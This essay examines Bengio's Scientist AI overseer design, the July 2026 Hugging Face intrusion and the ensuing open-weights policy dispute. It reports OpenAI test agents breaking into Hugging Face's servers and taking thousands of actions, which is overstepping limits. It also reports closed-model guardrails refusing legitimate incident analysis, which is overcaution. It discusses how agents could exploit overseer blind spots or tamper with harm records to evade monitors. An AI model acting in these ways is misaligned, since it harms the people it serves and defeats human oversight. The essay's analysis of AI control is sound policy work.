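Another option is a risk budget. The software adds up the estimated risk of every action it permits and stops the agent when the sum reaches, say, 1%. If the estimates are right, the total chance of harm stays within the budget even when the risks are linked. Bengio and colleagues mention such budgets in the 2026 paper but leave the design to future work. Designers would have to decide who gets a budget. If a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent and each uses up its own 1%, the company should expect about ten harms.

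Adding up the risks of individual actions is also not enough when the harm comes from their combination. For example, copying a password file, opening a connection to another computer and deleting a log may each look harmless on its own. Since the predictor keeps no memory, the software around it has to supply the agent's history with each question.

### Whether it could work in practice

An overseer has to understand an action well enough to recognise the harm in it. If an agent hides a subtle flaw in a program, an overseer that is much worse at programming will probably miss it. Checking an action often takes less skill than carrying it out, and an overseer needn't know how to steal passwords to notice an agent sending them to a stranger. But this advantage helps least against the most capable agents, which are the ones Bengio worries about most.

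His team's answer is to make the overseer about as capable as the agent. In the 2026 paper they claim that a Scientist AI could predict as well as ordinary language models with the same architecture, data and computing power, but they have not tested this. If they are right, LawZero would need roughly the resources of a leading AI company to train one. Running it would also be expensive, since the predictor may need to generate and average several explanations before judging a difficult action.

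Even a capable overseer might have blind spots that an agent could learn to exploit. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem.

Scientist AI may also arrive too late, because companies already use agents. For the short term, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to adapt existing language models into overseers that give short explanations of their risk estimates. The full version would come later, trained from scratch so that it doesn't pick up human goals by imitating people. This order is sensible, but the 2026 safety argument doesn't apply to the early version, because the argument requires a predictor that did not start as an ordinary language model. Until the full version exists, operators would rely on something closer to the guardrails they have now.

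The designers also have to define harm, which in the 2026 paper they do by choosing a harmful event and describing it in ordinary language. The paper calls defining harm a very difficult question and doesn't resolve it. It says that a definition able to withstand pressure from a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It argues that its own definition can be imperfect because it affects only what the overseer blocks, and no part of the training rewards the predictor for getting round it. This answers the worry about the predictor well, but an agent under oversight may still look for actions that the definition misses.

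An overseer that blocked anything harmful under any plausible interpretation would catch more of these actions, but it would also block many harmless ones. Another open problem in the 2024 paper is showing that an overseer won't be far too cautious.

As long as records of harm are accurate, "harm occurred" and "somebody recorded harm" fit the data equally well, so an overseer can't learn from the data alone which one it should prevent. If it only tries to prevent recorded harm, an agent could evade it by tampering with the records. The team suggests that the overseer consider both theories and treat the first act of tampering as a harm in itself.

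An operator can leave the overseer off, as Bengio conceded to Wiblin, and this objection has the weakest technical reply. Bengio hopes eventually to use the predictor to build agents that are safe without a separate guardrail. A careful company might well choose such an agent, but that wouldn't stop a criminal from choosing a different one. It is up to lawmakers, hosting companies and customers to make operators use an overseer.

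### Funding, progress and the question of release

LawZero (2025) launched with more than 15 researchers. It listed early donations from the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, without giving the amounts. The 2026 paper, some of whose authors work outside LawZero, also acknowledges the Gates Foundation and several public bodies, including the British research agency ARIA.

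The published work is mostly theory. The slot-machine test has public code, but it used no language model, and its problem was small enough for a computer to consider every theory. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and no trained Scientist AI, though it proposes tests, such as checking whether the predictor answers consistently when someone rephrases or translates a question. When LawZero launched, it called Scientist AI a "practical, effective" alternative to current agents, but it was therefore describing what it hoped to build.

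LawZero says AI should be a global public good, but it did not say in its launch statement or its July 2026 announcement whether it will publish a finished system's weights, its code, or only its methods. It has already begun publishing its methods, which seems fairly safe. Publishing the weights would be much harder to justify, because a Scientist AI as capable as a leading language model would be dangerous in many of the same ways.

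The predictor never declines to answer. In the 2026 design, separate software withholds risky answers, and the team says it would not release the predictor's answers without that software because doing so could lead to misuse. Anyone with the weights could run the predictor without the software, ask which of several laboratory procedures was most likely to produce a dangerous virus, and get an honest estimate. They could also turn the predictor into other kinds of system. The team says the predictor's answers contain enough information to recover the next-word predictions of an ordinary language model. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues explained that feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next question would turn it into an agent.

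The proposal to publish guardrails and withhold model weights doesn't make clear whether to publish Scientist AI, which is both a guardrail and a highly capable model. LawZero could keep the weights private and let operators send it their agents' proposed actions for checking, but that would slow the agents down and require companies to share sensitive information about their work. LawZero could instead publish smaller overseers for narrow jobs, such as checking payments. These would give criminals less to exploit but would be of little use for overseeing a general-purpose agent.

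## The 2026 dispute over open weights and the Hugging Face breach

The case for withholding weights depends on the benefits outweighing the drawbacks. In July 2026 a break-in at the model-sharing website Hugging Face exposed one of the drawbacks. AI agents got into the company's servers over a weekend and took thousands of actions there. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own models, which it had been testing. Hugging Face didn't know this when it began investigating, and its staff had to work out quickly what the agents had done.

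According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team wanted language models to reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events and list the credentials the intruders had touched. It first tried leading closed models through their APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and sent no stolen credentials outside the company.

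Hugging Face's own account therefore confirms the main claim, though some retellings exaggerate it. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had refused "a large part" of the work, not all of it. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the intrusion, but Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis. Other software had already alerted the company, which removed the intruders by closing the hole they had used, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials.

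Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a commercial interest in this story. But it wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose and test, before an attack, a model they can run themselves. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns defenders not to assume their tools will work on real attack material.

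### Why the guardrails blocked the defenders

A security team investigating a break-in has to show the model what the attacker typed. A classifier that reads the request therefore sees much the same text from the defender as it would from the attacker. Bayes' rule shows why this is a problem:

odds of an attacker after reading = odds before reading × P(text | attacker) / P(text | defender)

Suppose that 99 of every 100 people who submit such logs are defenders. If attackers and defenders are equally likely to send the text, the last fraction is 1, and the odds that the sender is an attacker stay at 1 to 99. A stricter threshold can't separate the two groups, so the operator can only block all 100 people or allow all 100. Adding "I am investigating a break-in" to the request doesn't help, because an attacker can type the same words.

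The task gives the classifier a little more information. Asking for a timeline of past commands is different from asking for the next command to run, and a classifier that also reads the answer could use that difference. Anthropic's list of hacking-related requests classes malware analysis as benign, so the refusals look more like false positives than intended results of the policy. Better classifiers could probably remove many of them, but some would remain because an attacker can also use a log analysis, for example to find out why an exploit failed.

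#### Verified access

The usual reply is that the operator should check the identity and work of security teams in advance, then give them a model with looser safeguards. In the example above, if the check keeps out 99% of attackers and admits every defender, the odds that a requester is an attacker fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Anthropic's Project Glasswing works this way, and its members never receive the weights, according to The Next Web.

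This answers much of the objection from the Hugging Face case, but it has practical limits. A company has to apply before it needs the access, and many small companies won't think to do so until after a break-in. The company still has to send the logs to the provider, even if they contain working passwords or customers' data. Attackers also have a reason to steal approved accounts, and the intruders at Hugging Face did collect credentials.

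The provider or a government also decides who qualifies. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi complained that after the June suspension, more than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos while the public still had no access to Fable. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* cites a ProMarket analysis arguing that Glasswing might break American antitrust law because its members share information and get a model that their competitors can't buy. Opening the programme to more companies would weaken the antitrust argument, but each new member would add another account that someone could misuse.

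### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The refusals quickly became a political issue. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that on 19 July David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, cited the breach and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Reports also emerged that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. A group of companies published a letter defending open weights four days after those reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

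The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Mozilla and Hugging Face. AI Central's *Cui Bono* names Microsoft and Meta as joint leaders with Nvidia. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 companies and organisations, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

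OpenAI's signature stands out because two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. A company could hold that view and still sign the letter, since it opposes "premature restrictions" without saying when a restriction would stop being premature.

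Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights, he wrote, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also rejected a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, because the people likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses. Anthropic and the signatories disagree about less than the publicity suggested:

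| | The letter | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Banning open weights | Opposes it | Opposes it |
| Control after release | The developer loses it | The developer loses it |
| Who gains most from broad access | Defenders | At least as likely to be attackers |
| Safety testing | Protections tied to demonstrated harms | Mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed |
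| Distillation | A normal technique; act only against unlawful copying | Crack down on industrial-scale copying |

#### The case for open weights

The letter argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that access to the weights lets many independent researchers examine a model, look for faults and build safeguards. It also argues that users with simple tasks can run a cheap specialised model instead of paying for the most capable one, and that competition among hosts and developers keeps prices down.

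Local control matters more for the Hugging Face case. A company that has the weights can keep its data on its own machines, and nobody can withdraw the model. The sudden loss of Fable 5 in June had just shown customers of closed models that they can lose access to a model they use. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about hacking credible but still considers open models important for sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing.

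#### The case for caution

Amodei's best argument is that releasing a model's weights is irreversible and that some attacks take much longer to defend against than others. Defenders can often fix a software flaw soon after they find it. Against a virus, they may need to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, which he says would take several years even in the best case. If a model could help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, giving the same model to every hospital would not remove that delay. The letter does not address this problem, because its examples of defence all come from cybersecurity.

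This is also why the disagreement about testing matters more than the others in the table. A developer can wait for demonstrated harm before restricting a closed model, but can't withdraw weights once they are published. The signatories reasonably prefer evidence to assumption, but for the most dangerous capabilities that evidence has to come from tests before release.

Amodei's proposal doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails testing. Unless methods such as removable modules make open models safer, as he hopes, a failed test could bar the developer from publishing the weights at all. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* similarly argues that mandatory testing could significantly restrict open models even without a ban. That is probably true for the most capable ones. But thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both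 let anyone publish any open model, whatever happens, and prevent catastrophes.

Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the US government's voluntary review of new models exempts American open-weight models, which is close to the opposite of what Amodei wants. Testing also needs an organisation to carry it out, and the American testing centre, formerly called CAISI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to cover Chinese models too, and thinks China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest.

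### Weighing the costs of withholding

Closed models are only a few months ahead, and not just in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate of just over four months for capabilities generally. So a developer that withholds its weights buys a delay, and a simple model shows what the delay is worth:

net benefit of withholding = T × (h − b) + p

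T is the delay in months, h is the harm avoided each month, b is the benefit that honest users lose each month, and p is the lasting value of what defenders get done during the delay. Suppose T is 5, h is 10 and b is 12, in arbitrary units. If defenders do nothing, withholding produces a net loss of 10. If they fix flaws worth 15, it produces a net gain of 5. If verified access restores half of the lost benefit and defenders do nothing, b falls to 6 and the net gain is 20.

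A longer delay increases the losses along with the savings, so it is not better in itself. Verified access and preparation matter more than the length of the delay. Both fit thezvi's argument that it is bad for defenders and attackers to have the same model, and that policy should give defenders a better one. For biology, h could be very large and p would be small over five months, since few defences are ready that soon.

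Nobody has good estimates of h or b, and the Hugging Face case doesn't provide any. The case does show that a security team can do useful work with an open model somewhat behind the best closed ones. This supports having some capable open model, but not publishing the strongest. The letter says that defenders need capabilities comparable to the attackers'. They may need them to stop an attack in progress, but the security team didn't need them to read an attack log.

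Hugging Face could manage without the closed models' weights because Z.ai had published its own, which an attacker could use too. While other developers keep publishing similar models, one company's decision to withhold its weights makes little difference to defenders or attackers. If every developer withheld them, both groups would lose much more, and a security team blocked by guardrails would have no open model to turn to. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open models are now Chinese and wants the US to make developing safer ones a national priority.

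### Who gains from each policy

Sacks also accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. The closed laboratories would benefit from restrictions, since a customer who can download a nearly equivalent model has less reason to pay for theirs. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are sincere, but that commercial considerations are a major factor. The companies are spending heavily, seeking money from public investors, and facing cheaper rivals.

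Anthropic's three proposals are chip controls, action against distillation, and mandatory testing. AI Central observes that they match Anthropic's commercial position, because the first two protect its investment in training. Mandatory testing would also be easier for a rich company that already tests its models than for a small one, although Amodei would exempt less capable models. But he opposed a ban on Chinese models, even though it would have protected Anthropic from its cheapest competitors, which is evidence against the claim that the company is simply protecting its business.

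The letter's supporters have similar interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when thousands of companies run their own. In the letter, supporters ask the government to expand access to computing power, while Anthropic wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China. Palantir had announced a partnership with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for government agencies. Start-ups want cheap models. Two days before the main letter, 179 of them had sent the White House their own letter, in which they treated access to foreign open models as a matter of survival.

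Some signatories stand to gain either way. Amazon, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells access to open models through its cloud service. Motives are a reason to check claims carefully, but they are about equally strong on both sides in this dispute and are not evidence of whether biology favours attackers.

### Open tools and scheduled releases

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a Linux Foundation project that companies launched in July, wants both guardrails and weights to be open. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* says that the guardrails, permissions and records around an agent should be as open to testing as the model. The alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August, when Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* listed their contributions. The contributions include Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, Mistral's Shieldstral,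 and Garak, a program that tests models for jailbreaks and data leaks.

Some of the tools limit what an agent can do instead of judging text. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing exact rules about which actions an agent may take, and Nvidia's OpenShell restricts which files and services the agent can reach. If the rules deny an agent access to the payroll database, rewording a prompt won't grant it. These controls avoid the problem that blocked Hugging Face because they don't depend on whether a log looks malicious.

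The alliance has also drafted a scheme called SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange), through which companies would confidentially report incidents and near misses so that others could learn which controls had failed. This work is useful to operators who want to be safe, but it does little about operators who don't. Nvidia replies, correctly, that closed models can be misused too, but the developer of a closed model can at least cut off a user who misuses it.

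The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes that Congress give American laboratories a safe harbour from antitrust liability. In return, any laboratory that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories want to cooperate against theft and other security threats, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that existing legal exemptions give only partial protection.

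The schedule addresses a real problem, because American companies release open models irregularly. Developers can't plan around them and often build on Qwen or DeepSeek instead. Gupta and his colleagues cite government tests that found such Chinese models far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. The safe harbour might also help laboratories privately share guardrails and jailbreak reports with one another.

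The outcome then depends on how strict the evaluation is. If it is strict, a laboratory could keep the safe harbour for years while its best models failed, unless it had to publish weaker ones instead. If it is lax, the law would push companies to publish weights they had good reason to withhold. The state of the American testing centre makes this a real risk. A laboratory that values its secrets more than antitrust protection could also decline the bargain.

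### What guardrails and weights each provide

A small firm can adapt and run a published guardrail, and an outside researcher can test and improve it, without the weights of the model it protects. But a guardrail only sorts text or blocks actions, so it couldn't have reconstructed the timeline of the Hugging Face attack. That takes a capable model, and a firm whose logs are too sensitive to send to anyone else needs the model's weights. A firm also needs the weights to retrain a model freely for a specialised job. CrowdStrike, a security company, is fine-tuning one of Nvidia's small open models to write the search queries its investigators use, and reports 96% accuracy in its own tests.

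Researchers need a model's weights to study safeguards inside it. Without them, they can't see the activations needed to train a probe, or fine-tune the model without restriction to find out how much fine-tuning a safeguard survives. They also can't reliably repeat an experiment if the provider may change the model between runs. Much of this research doesn't require the newest model, though results from an older one may not carry over to it.

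A company may be free to download a model but lack the hardware to run it. A reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a company without expensive servers could respond in the same way, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop machines would run GLM-5.2 well enough. Neither reader had tested that setup on an attack. A firm that couldn't afford the machines could run the weights on a rented server, but that would put the stolen credentials on someone else's hardware.
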